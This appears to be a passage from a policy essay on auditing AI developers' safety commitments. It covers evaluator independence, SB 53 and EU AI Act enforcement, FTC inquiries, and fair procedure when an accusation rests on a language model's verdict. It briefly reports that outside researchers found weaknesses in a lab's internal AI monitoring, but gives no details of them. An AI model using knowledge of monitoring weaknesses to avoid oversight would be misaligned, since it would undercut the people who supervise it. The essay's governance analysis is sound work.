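The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic announced its terms a month after the essay came out, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint, but the objection about revocable access still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

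OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge. OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase, so an auditor couldn't yet call the pledge broken unless it had a deadline.

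Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about outside access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But outside access can also improve security. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

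For now, different organisations suit different parts of an audit. A university group or nonprofit that takes no money from developers could use language models to check public documents. If the company agrees, embedded assessors could investigate questions that those documents don't settle. The yearly audits that Illinois plans to require from 2028 would make some of this work compulsory.

### What a reported breach sets in motion

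An auditor's report has no legal force of its own. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, so the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under the statute. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one, as Nolan and Forlini note. The three violations the Midas Project alleges would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, or $12 million if a court counted every missing risk tier separately.

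These are small sums for the companies. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A court case could hurt more than the fine, because the attorney general could obtain internal records and the company would have to explain its conduct in public.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work for the Commission, and these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Breaking a promise in a safety framework could undermine a developer's claim to comply with the Act, though it is not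 automatically an offence, because the Code of Practice is voluntary. The AI Office also receives the unredacted frameworks of the Code's signatories, so its staff could quickly complete some checks that outsiders can't.

Consumer protection law offers another route, including for promises that no AI statute covers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a deception case requires a claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. A company that tells business customers its agents run in a secure, isolated environment might be making such a claim. It would be harder to show that consumers relied on a risk tier in a governance document few of them have read.

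The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News also reported the subpoenas. A source told Curi that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

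The FTC has not said it is checking compliance with safety frameworks, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. But the demands show that a regulator can get information an outside auditor can't, such as safeguarding records that might reveal whether a company did what it described in public.

The inquiry may also affect evaluators. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that METR was under investigation, but CBS News described only a plan to request information from it, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). If regulators can obtain an assessor's files, they may learn of problems that a company redacted from the public report. Developers might respond by showing assessors less, which is another reason to require some access by law.

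### Making a fair accusation

A false accusation of breaking a safety law can drive away a company's customers, leave it with legal fees, and damage the reputations of staff who did nothing wrong. It can also expose the auditor to a defamation claim and make people less likely to believe the next report, even if that one is correct. The risk is considerable even with a model that wrongly flags 5% of kept obligations, because when real breaches are rare, half of those it flags can be false.

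Careless accusations could also discourage openness. Critics could make a detailed case about GPT-5.3-Codex partly because OpenAI had admitted in the system card that its monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report. A company that published less would have been harder to accuse. Auditors can reduce this problem by crediting disclosure and reporting missing evidence as prominently as breaches.

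The company should have a chance to reply before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured way to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For a single commitment, the auditor could send the exact wording, its interpretation of that wording, the evidence and one specific question, and allow perhaps two weeks for an answer. If the company points to a document that the search missed, the auditor should repeat the check. If the company only disputes the interpretation, the auditor can publish the company's argument beside the verdict.

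The auditor should also disclose what changed after the company saw the draft. Jurkovic and colleagues did this in their review of Anthropic's report, where they said they had made minor changes after the company's feedback but had not changed any conclusion.

A regulator should treat a model's verdict as a lead, because the model is interpreting documents and has no first-hand knowledge of what the company did. To win a penalty, California's attorney general would need evidence such as the published framework, dated records and testimony from staff. A lawyer can question those staff about what the company did, but a model asked to defend its verdict can only produce more text. The model would be most useful for helping investigators decide which promise to examine and which records to request.

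FTC staff have already tried software in this role, in a pilot where Zimmeck and colleagues' program picked out children's apps. Someone would still have had to run those apps to confirm a breach. The equivalent step for OpenAI's missing risk tiers would be for the attorney general to request the internal model reports in which the company says it documents its assessments.
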